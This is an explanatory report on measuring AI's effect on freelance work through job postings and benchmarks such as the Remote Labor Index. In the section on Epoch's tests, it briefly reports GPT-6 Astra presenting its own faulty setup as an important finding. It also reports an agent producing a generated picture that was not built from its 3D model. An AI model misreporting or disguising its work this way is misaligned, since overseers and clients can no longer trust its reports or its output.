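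P is the number of postings for task *k*, counted *h* months after month *t*, and ΔC is the change in the task's capability score in month *t*. The task effect *a* accounts for some tasks always having more postings than others. The time effect *d* removes anything that changes all tasks equally in a given month, such as a holiday or a general fall in platform traffic. The evaluator estimates the equation separately for each delay *h*, from zero to perhaps 24 months. Economists call this method *local projections*.

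The result is a series of values for β, one for each delay. If β is −0.005 at six months, a 20-point improvement in AI goes with about 10 percent fewer postings six months later. Here is an example in which AI gets 20 points better at translation in January and 20 points better at video editing in July. The figures show postings as a percentage of what they would have been without the improvement:

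| Months after the improvement | Translation | Video editing | Average fall |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0% |
| 3 | 96 | 94 | 5% |
| 6 | 90 | 90 | 10% |
| 9 | 86 | 86 | 14% |
| 12 | 86 | 86 | 14% |

Layoffs in April might explain why translation fell after three months, but they can't explain why video editing also fell after three months, since that was in October. A useful measure of the delay is the time until half of the eventual fall appears. Postings here eventually fall 14 percent, and they are down 7 percent a little over four months after the improvement.

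With real data the estimates would be much rougher, partly because a new model usually improves at many tasks at once. If it gains 15 points in translation and 5 in bookkeeping, the time effect removes the average gain of 10 points. The evaluator can learn only from the difference between the two gains, and would learn nothing if both tasks had gained 10 points. New improvements also keep coming, so a fall in postings nine months after one model's release may be a reaction to its successor. To account for this, the equation should also include each task's earlier score changes and its previous postings.

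The switching threshold can make clients seem slow to react when they have no reason to switch. For the $20 jobs in the earlier example, a rise in AI's success rate from 20 to 70 percent would have no effect at any delay, so an evaluator who included many such jobs would get a small β. It would help to estimate the threshold for each task and measure the delay from the month in which AI crossed it.

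*Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, by Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, finds that demand for labor falls in tasks after their exposure to AI rises, though overall employment changes only modestly because firms that adopt AI also grow. The paper measures exposure instead of testing what AI can do, so its result supports the view that demand falls after a capability appears but doesn't show how long that takes.

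Changes in access to a tool could supply more dates for measuring how fast the market reacts. Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in April 2023, and Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe how Kreitmeir and Raschky used the ban to study programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code. A researcher could study freelance clients the same way, by checking whether Italian clients posted more writing jobs during the ban than clients elsewhere. Suitable data exist, since Demirci and colleagues already counted postings by country and week. However, the ban was short and some people got around it. The test would also show only how fast clients react once they know a tool. It would leave out the time they take to hear of a new tool and trust it, which may be most of the delay.

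### If postings fall before the score rises

An evaluator should also use the equation to check whether postings fall in the months *before* an improvement. If they do, the obvious explanation is some other cause, such as a slump that had already started. But there are three other possible explanations, and each would have different implications for a tracking system.

Postings may fall before a tool is released because clients are waiting for it. A business that hears a better video generator is coming next month may put off a $400 promotional video. If this is the cause, postings should start falling around the announcement, and they should fall more for work that can wait than for urgent work, such as a video for an event next week. They should recover if the tool turns out to be bad.

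AI may also have been able to do the work already, and the evaluator tested for it too late. This would be the most valuable case. The evaluator can check by running the test on older models, if they are still available. If a model from six months earlier passes, the evaluator dated the capability too late, and postings didn't fall before it appeared.

The test may also be harder than the work clients buy. An evaluator might require a translated contract to be free of legal errors, while most clients just want to understand an email. Clients would then switch to AI well before the score reached the evaluator's passing mark. Asking former clients to judge the outputs might reveal this, but rerunning the test on old models wouldn't.

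### Does freelancing move before the wider labor market?

Upwork and Ramp both say that freelancing shows what will happen elsewhere, but for different reasons. Upwork says businesses turn to freelancers first when they want to innovate and adapt, which implies that freelance demand for a skill should rise before demand for employees does. Ramp argues that freelancers are the easiest workers to stop using, which implies that freelance demand should fall first. Ramp expects the effects to take years to show in the whole workforce, which includes many nurses, cooks and builders, and says that replacing some freelancers doesn't imply a loss of jobs overall.

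Neither company tests its claim against what later happened to employees. *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026), by researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, provides one possible test. It uses US job postings that the data company Lightcast gathers from company websites and job boards. It measures each occupation's exposure to AI with a score from Anthropic that runs from 0 to 1 and takes account of whether people actually use AI to automate the occupation's tasks. It compares occupations scoring at least 0.2 with the rest for each quarter from 2018 to 2025.

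Postings for the more exposed occupations fell behind, but the decline started before 2022. The trend did not clearly change after ChatGPT's release, and the gap stopped growing after 2023. If employers were following freelance clients with a delay of a year or two, a new gap should have opened in 2024 or 2025. It didn't, which counts against the freelance market leading by that long, though employers could still follow later.

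The test isn't very sensitive. Fewer than 10 percent of postings were for occupations scoring 0.4 or more, so the exposed group includes many jobs in which AI automates only a modest part of the work. However, the researchers got similar results with other cutoffs. The early decline is also a reason for caution about the freelance studies, because whatever was reducing employers' demand for exposed work before ChatGPT's release could have been reducing clients' demand too. Teutloff and colleagues found that exposed and unexposed postings moved alike before the release, which is some reassurance, at least for the platform they studied.

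The payroll evidence looks more favorable to Upwork and Ramp. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses records from ADP, a payroll company that processes pay for about one in six American workers. In the paper's latest revision, employment among people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in highly exposed occupations between November 2022 and June 2026, and grew by about 10 percent in less exposed ones. The exposed group was therefore about 19 percent below where it would have been if it had kept pace (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

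*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports that the gap was 15 percent a year earlier. Freelance writing postings had fallen substantially by the middle of 2023, which might suggest that AI affected freelancers two or three years before it affected young employees.

But that compares new freelance jobs with the total number of people employed, and the total always changes slowly. Suppose a firm has 100 employees aged 22 to 25. Each year 30 percent of them leave or turn 26, and the firm hires 30 replacements. If it cuts its hiring by a third, to 20 a year, it has 90 young employees after one year, 83 after two and about 78 after three. The firm reacted immediately, but the effect on its headcount builds up over years.

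The fair comparison is between freelance postings and *hiring*, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that reduced hiring accounts for most of the gap. Studies of hiring disagree about when it began to weaken:

| Measure | When exposed work began to fall behind |
|---|---|
| Freelance writing postings | Within eight months of ChatGPT's release |
| All US job postings, in the New York Fed study | Before 2022 |
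| Early-career hiring, in a 2026 study by Tucker | Right after ChatGPT's release, possibly earlier |
| Junior hiring at firms that adopted AI, in a 2025 study by Hosseini and Lichtinger | After 2023 |

Stanford Digital Economy Lab describes Tucker's study, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe Hosseini and Lichtinger's. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, also cites American and British studies in which hiring of young workers exposed to AI began to weaken in 2022. Depending on which measure an evaluator chose, the freelance market would react about a year before employers, at the same time, or after them.

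The difference between hiring and headcount may also explain why the New York Fed and payroll studies seem to conflict. In the example, hiring drops once and then stays level, while employment keeps falling for years. A gap in postings that stopped growing after 2023 is therefore compatible with a gap in young people's employment that was still growing in 2026. A general cut in hiring would also affect young workers most, because older workers already have jobs. That would fit Liberty Street Economics' finding that postings for junior and senior roles in exposed occupations moved roughly in parallel.

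This doesn't settle whether AI caused either gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the gap they measured remains when they exclude technology firms or account for interest rates and remote work. It also kept growing long after interest rates peaked. But it shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before people widely used generative AI, and the gap is larger in their ADP sample than in national surveys. They call their findings descriptive, and since AI may not have caused the gap, it doesn't prove that AI affected freelancers first.

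Researchers have studied both freelance and employed translators, but the two studies don't show which group lost work first. Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labor markets in the United States after Google Translate became an app in 2010, and found that translator employment did worse where people used Google Translate more. Yilmaz and colleagues' freelance data start only in 2016, six years after the app came out.

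### Late for evaluators, early for statisticians

Freelance postings can lag behind AI capability and still register its effect on paid work before official employment statistics do. OpenAI finished training the model behind ChatGPT in early 2022 and released the chatbot that November, and postings for writing had fallen clearly by mid-2023. Testing the model would have shown what it could do sooner, but the postings offered earlier evidence than employment statistics of whether AI was replacing paid work.

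Official figures are slow to reflect a new AI capability mainly because they group work into occupations and industries too broad to show changes in a single task. Publication delay matters less, since the US jobs report usually comes out within a week or so of the end of the month. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* tries to get around the broad categories by tracking young workers in occupations exposed to AI every month, and it presents specific groups of workers as a possible leading indicator for the economy. Freelance data would need to add detail about tasks to be worth using alongside it.

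Quickly published figures are of little use if they are too noisy. Upwork reported that new US contracts for content writing grew 15 percent from July to August 2025, and those for language tutoring and interpretation grew 162 percent. It took this as a sign that AI was increasing demand for human skills. Over 2025 as a whole, however, Vollna counted a 32 percent fall in Upwork's writing postings. The two sources count different things, but clients' need for interpreters is unlikely to have more than doubled in a month, so an evaluator who relied on the August figures would probably have misjudged demand.

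## Do freelance markets and benchmarks give the same picture?

Evaluators can test a new AI model before clients react to it by giving it a real freelance project and comparing its work with a professional's. The Remote Labor Index (RLI), a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, does this with 240 projects. When it came out in October 2025, the best AI agent (a system that uses software and other tools to work through a task by itself) matched the professional on only 2.5 percent of them. Yet writing jobs had started disappearing from freelance platforms almost three years earlier. These results can both be right, mainly because they concern different kinds of work and different standards of success.

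### How the Remote Labor Index works

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, started from Upwork's 64 categories of work and dropped those that would be hard to test, such as local photography, which requires someone on the spot, and search engine optimization, which takes a long time to show results. They also left out work that needs contact with the client, such as tutoring and customer service. They then advertised on Upwork in the remaining 43 categories, recruited 358 experienced freelancers and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. They added a few dozen projects from other sources, mostly work that people had published online. After several rounds of checking, 240 projects in 23 categories remained.

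Each project has a client's brief, the files needed to do the work and the professional's finished version. In one, the client wants a 60-second animated advertisement to accompany a voiceover they supply for a tree-care company. The median project cost $200 and took the professional 11.5 hours. The averages are higher, at $633 and 28.9 hours, because a few projects took over 100 hours or cost over $10,000.

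Three human judges compare the AI's version of each project with the professional's. They decide by majority whether it meets the brief as well as the professional's does and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The share of projects that pass is the *automation rate*. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the benchmark's leaderboard, the judges agree 94.4 percent of the time. This is only limited evidence that their judgments are reliable, because nearly all projects fail, and two judges who each passed a random 2.5 percent of projects would agree 95 percent of the time.

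Mazeika and colleagues also define a measure called *autoflation*, which is closer to a platform's spending figures. It is the percentage by which the projects' total cost falls if the client uses AI wherever it succeeds and is cheaper. Suppose three projects cost $100, $200 and $700, and an AI can do only the first, for $10. The automation rate is 33 percent, but the total cost falls from $1,000 to $910, so autoflation is 9 percent. An evaluator comparing the benchmark with job postings should use the automation rate, and one comparing it with GSV should use autoflation.

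### From 2.5 to 41.3 percent

| Date | Best system | Automation rate | Projects passed |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The last column gives the whole number of projects out of 240 that matches each percentage. Chance can't explain the rise, because the 95 percent interval is about 1 to 5 percent for the October 2025 score and 12 to 21 percent for Fable 5's. Smaller differences are less certain. In July 2026, for example, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3 percent, a gap of only five projects.

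Some reports, including The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, give Fable 5's score as 16.1 percent. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that this earlier figure covers only 218 projects because American export controls had interrupted the test. Even if Fable 5 had failed all 22 remaining projects, it would have scored 14.6 percent.

The November figure comes from Anthropic's own comparison. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports it along with scores of about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. An evaluator should check that the budget, setup and judging matched July's before treating the whole rise from 15.8 to 41.3 percent as an improvement in the model. Price cuts also matter, because the same budget buys more work from a cheaper model, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announces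 a lower price than for the previous versions.

### Better models or better conditions?

The agents also got much more time, better software and larger budgets between October 2025 and July 2026. At launch, they could spend up to $30 per project. They had one hour and little of the software they needed, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review by the research group Epoch AI. By July, they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a powerful graphics processor for projects that needed one. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the new spending limits as $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5.

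The July agents also had a critic, a second AI agent that opened the files, compared them with the brief and sent the work back if it found problems. This continued until the critic accepted the work or the money ran out. The Center for AI Safety found that the critic improved results in practice, but didn't measure by how much.

The scores in between suggest how much the other changes helped. Brand and Burnham report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored under 4 percent even with the longer time limit and more software, so those two changes alone probably didn't raise scores much. The critic could explain more of the later rise from 4.2 percent for Opus 4.6 to 8.3 percent for Opus 4.8. It can't explain why Fable 5 scored nearly twice as much as Opus 4.8, since both models had a critic. Fable 5 had three times the budget, but its tokens (the units of text that developers charge for) cost more, and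 the Center for AI Safety set both limits so that most projects would finish below them. Most of the difference between these two scores probably came from the model.

To measure the two effects properly, an evaluator would run an old and a new model under both the old and the new conditions. Suppose the old model scores 2.5 percent under the old conditions and 5 percent under the new ones, while the new model scores 9 and 15.8 percent. Switching to the new model then adds 6.5 points under the old conditions and 10.8 under the new ones. The model's share of the total rise has no single value because a better model also makes better use of time and money.

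The budget matters to clients as well. Suppose hiring someone for the median project costs $220, including $20 of the client's time, and checking the AI's work also takes $20 of the client's time. If an attempt costs $50, the switching threshold is 70/220, or about 32 percent. If it costs $150, the threshold is 77 percent. An agent that succeeds on 41 percent of projects would be worth trying at the first price but not at the second. Most attempts cost less than the limit, but an evaluator should still publish the average cost next to the score.

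### An AI judge was too generous

Human judging is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge. It adjusted the judge to give the correct overall rate for four earlier models, about 3 percent, and then tried it on two new ones:

| Model | Human judges | Automated judge |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The automated judge's scores were 2.9 and 2.3 times too high. It ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it may be good enough to tell which of two models is better. But an evaluator who switched from human to automated judging halfway through a series would see a jump in capability that hadn't happened.

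One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how this can happen. The client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made a crude 3D model, then used an image generator to produce an attractive picture that wasn't made from the 3D model. A judge has to inspect the shapes in the 3D file to notice this. AI agents are still weak at operating 3D software, and a hurried client might not notice the mismatch either.

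### Longer projects weren't harder

In some fields, including coding, AI fails more often on work that takes a person longer, as many people expect. On the RLI, however, the Center for AI Safety found that AI's success rate stayed level or rose slightly as the hours a professional needed increased. AI could not yet transcribe music or test a real-time video game, which a skilled person can do fairly quickly. It could finish in minutes some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours.

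This could still be consistent with Teutloff and colleagues' finding that postings fell most for short writing and translation jobs, because a level curve across all kinds of work can hide a falling curve within each kind. Suppose AI completes 50 percent of short coding projects and 40 percent of long ones, but only 10 percent of short music projects and no long ones. A benchmark with 10 short and 40 long coding projects, and 40 short and 10 long music projects, would show a success rate of 18 percent on short work and 32 percent on long work, even though AI did worse on long projects in both fields.

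Fable 5's 38 successes are spread over 23 categories, which leaves too few per category to test this. Until someone tests it, evaluators shouldn't use a project's length to predict whether AI can do it unless they also know what kind of project it is.

### Other benchmarks of paid work

OpenAI's *SWE-Lancer*, an early freelance benchmark from February 2025, used more than 1,400 Upwork jobs, worth $1 million in total, all on software for one company, Expensify. The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, passed automated tests on 26.2 percent of the coding jobs in the benchmark's public part. That is ten times the best RLI score eight months later, which shows how much scores depend on the kind of work.

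Upwork's benchmark, UpBench, also uses jobs that clients paid for. Expert freelancers write a checklist for each job, mark the AI's work against it and explain what is wrong so that the AI can try again. UpBench can therefore measure how much human feedback helps, whereas agents on the RLI get no human help.

GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, gives a far more favorable picture of AI. Brand and Burnham compared it with the RLI and with APEX-Agents, a benchmark of banking, consulting and legal tasks from the hiring company Mercor:

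| | RLI | APEX-Agents | GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 240 | 480 | 1,320 |
| Main type of work | Design, video, audio and other media | Banking, consulting and law | Research and writing |
| Source | Past freelance projects | Written by professionals | Written by professionals |
| Average human time | 29 hours | 2 hours | 7 hours |
| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 30% | 74% |

The RLI and GDPval scores are the most comparable because both come from experts who compared the AI's work with a person's. Brand and Burnham attribute the difference to the RLI's longer projects and to AI's general weakness with images, sound and video. The RLI leans toward such work because judges have to be able to see or hear the result. The available tools also limited the agents. The test computers ran Linux, which has no version of Photoshop, and one setup relied on a video generator that rendered on-screen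 text poorly.

Brand and Burnham expect AI to become more useful as it progresses on all three benchmarks, but they don't think high scores would mean AI could take over whole professions. Each task comes with clear instructions, and the agent delivers its work once, without asking questions or getting feedback. APEX-Agents is a little more realistic because it includes irrelevant and half-finished files that the agent has to ignore, while the RLI and GDPval provide only what the agent needs. Brand and Burnham consider that more natural for freelance work than for an office job, since freelancers usually get little context.

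### Work that is nearly good enough

Epoch AI then tested whether AI could do the work of Epoch's own staff. Six models attempted 11 tasks in areas such as graphic design, short research reports and research planning (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got its own Google account and about as much background as a new employee would. It had one attempt and no human help.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. But Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22 percent of runs produced no answer, then reported this as an important finding about the models it was testing. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra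 at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that when Epoch repeated the exercise in November, none of the six models tested, including these two, met its standard.

A model can meet most criteria and still complete almost no tasks if each task requires meeting all of its criteria. Suppose a task has ten criteria and the model has an independent 65 percent chance of meeting each one. It meets all ten only about 1 percent of the time. If its chance on each rises to 95 percent, it meets all ten about 60 percent of the time. Real criteria aren't independent, but the example suggests why an automation rate can stay near zero for years and then climb quickly.

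Clients can benefit from AI long before it can complete a whole project. A client who gets two-thirds of a usable report from a chatbot may finish it without hiring anyone, or may hire a freelancer for a much smaller job. The RLI counts such a report as a failure, the same as an empty file.

### Why writing jobs disappeared while agents were failing

Clients had already stopped posting many writing jobs in 2023, when chatbots were weaker than the agents that scored 2.5 percent on the RLI in 2025. A slow reaction by clients therefore can't explain the contrast between the writing postings and the first RLI scores.

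The kind of work explains much of the difference. The postings that fell were for text work, while most RLI projects require a drawing, a video, a 3D model or something else that early chatbots couldn't produce. GDPval is a better match for writing jobs, and by early 2026 the best model equaled or beat the professional on 74 percent of GDPval tasks. Even in 2025, the few RLI projects that agents completed included written reports, as well as logos, advertising images and sound effects, according to Scale Labs.

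The jobs also differ in size. An "About Us" page might take a writer an hour or two, while the median RLI project takes 11.5 hours. Length alone may not make a project harder for AI, but RLI projects often require several files that have to fit together. In some failed architecture projects, a house changed shape from one picture to the next. Scale Labs found that 36 percent of failed projects were incomplete and 18 percent had technical problems such as corrupt files. Someone who asks a chatbot for one page of text is unlikely to have either problem.

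Clients can also accept lower-quality work, especially when it costs almost nothing. A café owner may prefer a dull, free menu description to a good one for $80. Suppose AI matches the professional on 3 of 100 jobs. On another 15, its work is worse but good enough for the client, and on 12 more the client can fix it in half an hour. The automation rate would be 3 percent, but postings could fall by as much as 30 percent.

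The fall in freelance postings is better evidence of what clients will use than of whether AI can match a professional. A benchmark could measure both if its judges assessed separately whether the AI's work is as good as the professional's and whether the client would accept it at a tenth of the price.

### A benchmark can get harder by itself

When clients start using AI for a type of job, they stop posting it. A benchmark built from current postings then contains fewer of the jobs that AI can do, so AI scores worse on it. This *selection problem* can completely hide AI's progress.

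Suppose clients originally wanted 100 jobs done each week. The table shows what happens as AI improves and more clients switch to it:

| Jobs AI can do | Of those, still posted | All jobs still posted | Score on the original 100 jobs | Score on jobs still posted |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 20 | 100 | 20% | 20% |
| 40 | 10 | 70 | 40% | 14% |
| 60 | 6 | 46 | 60% | 13% |

AI can do three times as many jobs in the last row as in the first, but its score on jobs still posted has fallen from 20 to 13 percent. An evaluator who built a new benchmark from each month's postings would conclude that AI was getting slightly worse at freelance work.

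Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from Epoch's staff tests because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Dropping the task made sense for finding out what AI still can't do, but the remaining tasks leave out one of its clearest successes.

The RLI has less of this problem over time because its projects stay the same, so its rise from 2.5 to 41.3 percent doesn't depend on which jobs clients stopped posting. But Mazeika and colleagues recruited freelancers in 2025, when many writers had already lost work, and freelancers who had left Upwork couldn't sell them samples. The original mix of projects may therefore contain too little of the work that AI had already taken over. It is hard to tell how large this effect is because the samples came from past projects, some of which may have been several years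 old.

A fixed set of projects has the opposite weakness, since it slowly stops resembling what clients buy. UpBench is meant to keep adding recent jobs, which would keep it current but expose it to the selection problem.

An evaluator who knows how many jobs AI has removed from the market can correct for selection. In the second row, AI has removed 30 of the 100 jobs and can do 14 percent of the remaining 70, or 10 jobs, so it can do 40 of the original 100. The correction works only if AI caused the whole loss and its work satisfied the clients.

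### What postings and benchmarks each leave out

| | Job postings | Benchmarks such as the RLI |
|---|---|---|
| Which AI system did the work | Unknown | Known |
| Models not yet released | No information | Developers can test them |
| Capabilities clients haven't tried | Invisible | Measurable |
| Why AI fails | Visible only in some repair jobs | Judges can inspect each failure |
| Work nobody has made a test for | Included if clients post it | Missing |
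| Work needing contact with the client | Included | The RLI leaves it out |
| Lower quality that clients accept | Reflected in lost postings | Counts as failure |
| Main outside influence | The economy, fees and search traffic | Budget, tools and judges |

AI could become very good at customer service without changing the RLI score, because the benchmark has no customer service projects. Freelance postings might fall, but many companies handle customer service through employees or contractors they never hire on a freelance platform, so the improvement might not appear in either measure.

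### Testing whether the two agree

One way to test whether the benchmark and the market agree is to check whether postings later fall most in the categories where AI improved most on the benchmark. Comparing the overall automation rate with the overall fall in postings can't show this, because each is an average over a different mix of work. The RLI uses Upwork's categories, and the joint study by OpenAI and Upwork already tracks postings in 63 of them, so the data would be fairly easy to match.

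For each category, the evaluator would record how much the automation rate rose between two dates. They would then measure how far postings fell over the next six to twelve months, compared with what they would have expected without AI. Ranking the categories on both measures avoids having to assume that a 10-point gain always removes the same share of postings. Here is an invented example:

| Category | Gain in automation rate | Later fall in postings | Difference in rank |
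|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Logos | 30 points | 25% | 1 |
| Short articles | 25 points | 30% | 1 |
| Video editing | 20 points | 5% | 1 |
| Interior design pictures | 10 points | 10% | 1 |
| Music transcription | 0 points | 0% | 0 |

*Spearman's rank correlation* measures how closely the two rankings agree. It is 1 when they are identical and −1 when they are exactly reversed. The formula is 1 − 6D/(n(n² − 1)), where D is the sum of the squared differences in rank and n is the number of categories. Here D is 4 and n is 5, so the correlation is 0.8. With only five categories, though, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that high about once in 15 tries. With all 23 RLI categories, even a correlation of about 0.4 would be unlikely to arise by chance.

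The RLI is currently too small to rank categories by AI success rate. It has about ten projects per category, and if AI completes two out of ten, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 51 percent. With 100 projects per category and 20 successes, the range would be 13 to 29 percent, but that would require judging 2,300 projects by hand for every model. The automated judge would be cheaper, but it might grade more leniently in some categories than in others, which would distort the ranking.

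Each disagreement between benchmarks and freelance markets would be worth examining. If AI did well on video editing benchmarks but job postings held steady, the evaluator could ask some clients to try an agent on their next job, to find out whether cost or unfamiliarity was stopping them from using one. If postings for interior design pictures fell while AI still failed most such projects in the benchmark, the evaluator could ask former clients whether they would have used the AI's failed attempts.

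Audio work would be a good first test of whether clients post fewer jobs once AI can do them. Agents completed some sound-effect and vocal-separation projects in 2025, but audio postings had fallen by only 7 percent in Demirci and colleagues' data, which end in July 2023. If clients do respond this way, postings for those jobs should have become scarcer since then, while postings for music transcription, which AI still couldn't do in July 2026, should have held up better.

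## How could evaluators build a tracking system from these signals?

An evaluator could track AI capability through freelance markets by counting postings for the same tasks every month, testing AI on a sample of those jobs, and deciding in advance how large a change would be meaningful. Researchers and companies have already done most of these steps, but separately and usually only once.

| Part | What exists | What an evaluator would have to add |
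|---|---|---|
| Data | Platforms' records, payment records, and a public index that stopped in 2024 | An agreement with a platform to release monthly counts |
| Task list | OpenAI and Upwork's list of over 400 tasks | Regular audits of the model that sorts postings |
| Measures | Counts, prices and bids in one-off studies | The same measures for every task, every month |
| Comparison work | Groups chosen for single studies | Groups fixed and published in advance |
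| Benchmark runs | Tests on a few hundred freelance jobs | Repeated tests on the same tasks as the counts |
| Alarms and forecasts | Statistical methods from other fields | Rules and predictions registered before the data arrive |

### The Online Labour Index

The closest precedent is the Online Labour Index (OLI), which University of Oxford researchers launched in 2016 to measure demand for online freelance work. Kässi and Lehdonvirta's *Online Labour Index* describes software that regularly visited Upwork, Freelancer.com, PeoplePerHour, Guru and Amazon Mechanical Turk, saved each site's list of open jobs, and counted a job as new if it had not appeared on any earlier visit. These five sites received about 70 percent of the traffic to online labor platforms.

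The software missed jobs that opened and closed between two visits, so the researchers published an index, with May 2016 set to 100, instead of a total. The index is accurate as long as the share of missed jobs stays the same. If clients hired faster, the software would miss more jobs and the index would fall, even if clients posted as many jobs as before.

Kässi (2016) writes in *How the Online Labour Index is constructed* that the software also recorded whether each job was open, in progress or completed. An evaluator could use these records to work out how many postings lead to a hire.

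The OLI's main weakness for measuring AI capability is that it sorts work into only six occupations. One of them, writing and translation, covers everything from advertising copy to academic papers. The index has also moved for reasons unrelated to what clients needed. In April and May 2017 it jumped from 105 to 140, which Kässi and Lehdonvirta traced to several platforms running marketing campaigns at the same time.

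In 2020 the researchers added three Spanish-language and three Russian-language platforms to the Online Labour Index. *Online Labour Index 2020* (Stephany, Kässi and colleagues, 2021) describes how they used *chain linking* to avoid a sudden jump. Suppose the old index stands at 80 in September, when the enlarged set of platforms has 5,000 new postings. If the enlarged set has 5,250 in October, an increase of 5 percent, the index also rises by 5 percent, to 84. An evaluator would need this method whenever a platform, comparison group or classifier changed.

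Data collection for the Online Labour Index stopped in September 2024 because of limits on access, according to the Online Labour Observatory's *Decoding the Online Labour Index (2016–2024)*. The existing data could still be useful because they start well before the pandemic, unlike the data in the large posting studies. But the Observatory considers the demand figures most comparable from 2021 onwards, so they are less reliable for the pre-pandemic years an evaluator would most want.

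### Getting the data

Restarting the OLI by the same method would now break Upwork's rules. Upwork's *Use bots and other automation properly* prohibits scraping (automatically collecting data from web pages), even for people with an approved key to its programming interface. Upwork gives these keys only to accounts with at least $25,000 in lifetime earnings or spending, and only for personal or internal use. Each key allows 40,000 requests a day, which is enough to cover the roughly 6,000 postings a day implied by Vollna's count of 2.2 million in 2025, so the obstacle is getting permission. MTurk's *Acceptable Use Policy* also bans scraping, with an exception for some workers' tools.

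An evaluator could buy counts from a data company instead. O'Kane warns in *Using Online Labor Market Data to Measure AI Impact* that such data are expensive to collect and clean, and that the skill lists used to sort them need frequent updates. She is research director at Lightcast, which sells such data. The buyer should ask whether the platforms allow the collection, because a supply that breaks their rules could end without notice.

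A partnership with a platform would be better. The platform could sort postings on its own computers and release only monthly totals for each task, so nobody outside it would read clients' descriptions of unreleased products. OpenAI and Upwork's joint study treated OpenAI's data similarly, using a language model to sort ChatGPT conversations that no researcher read. Very small totals might still identify a client, so the platform would have to combine or withhold them.

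Payment records would show whether clients who stop hiring freelancers start buying AI, as Stevens's records did for Ramp's customers. To connect this to particular tasks, someone would have to match a payments company's customers with a platform's clients. A third party that both companies trust could do this and release only totals, but the matching would probably be the hardest part of the system to arrange.

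### A task list that stays fixed

Chin and colleagues have already built a suitable task list. They started with more than 3,000 descriptions of activities, written with a language model's help from Upwork's categories and past postings. Software grouped descriptions with similar meanings, and a language model and human reviewers cleaned up the groups, leaving just over 400 tasks. The definitions are the same for every period, so a task doesn't appear to shrink when Upwork renames a category.

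One posting can count toward several tasks. A request for an AI-generated advertisement might fall under both "Create and produce videos" and "Create and edit AI-generated video". Postings contain a little over three tasks on average, so a single missing posting could lower three series. To avoid this, an evaluator could count a posting with three tasks as a third of a posting for each task. To cover new kinds of work, the evaluator could add tasks to the list once a year, leave the old definitions unchanged, and start each new series from the year its task was added.

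A larger problem is that a language model has to sort the postings, and a change in its error rate can look like a change in demand. Suppose clients post 180,000 jobs a month, of which 400 are for translating product manuals. The model finds 360 of these and wrongly adds 0.05 percent of the other postings, or about 90, for a total of 450. An updated model finds the same 360 but wrongly adds only 0.02 percent of the others, or about 36, for a total of 396. The count falls by 12 percent even though clients posted the same jobs and both models sort more than 99.9 percent of postings correctly.

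Changes like this can happen even if the evaluator changes nothing. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes *version drift*, in which a provider keeps the same model but changes its filters or settings, from *product drift*, in which the provider replaces or removes the model behind a name. Either can make an earlier audit out of date, and the audit's results would not show this. The evaluator can avoid both by downloading a model's weights and running the same copy every month with the same instructions.

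The model's instructions also affect the labels. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, found that small changes in wording or the choice of model could shift results by 12 to 85 percentage points. They recommend labeling the same texts several times with each of several prompts and models to see how much the labels vary. They also warn that a model with 95 percent accuracy can produce badly biased estimates if its errors are related to what the researcher is studying. For example, if clients start asking for someone to "polish my ChatGPT draft", a model might move those jobs from writing to editing, and its errors would be concentrated in the work that AI is changing.

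An evaluator can audit the sorting with a method from *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), a study of AI judges that score other AI systems. Li had the judge repeatedly rescore a fixed set of human-scored examples. Because the examples never changed, any lasting change in the scores had to come from the judge. When Li secretly swapped one Gemini model for another, the method detected the change in all 60 runs.

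For postings, the fixed set would be old job descriptions that people had sorted by hand. In the translation example, 80 percent of the postings that the first model assigns to the task belong there, compared with 91 percent for the second. Checking about 200 of the postings each model assigns to the task would probably reveal the difference. A fixed set can't show whether the model correctly sorts postings with new wording, so people would also have to sort a fresh sample every quarter.

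### Five measures for each task

The main measure would be *relative log postings*, which is the difference-in-differences comparison on a logarithmic scale:

R = log(P₁/P₀) − log(C₁/C₀).

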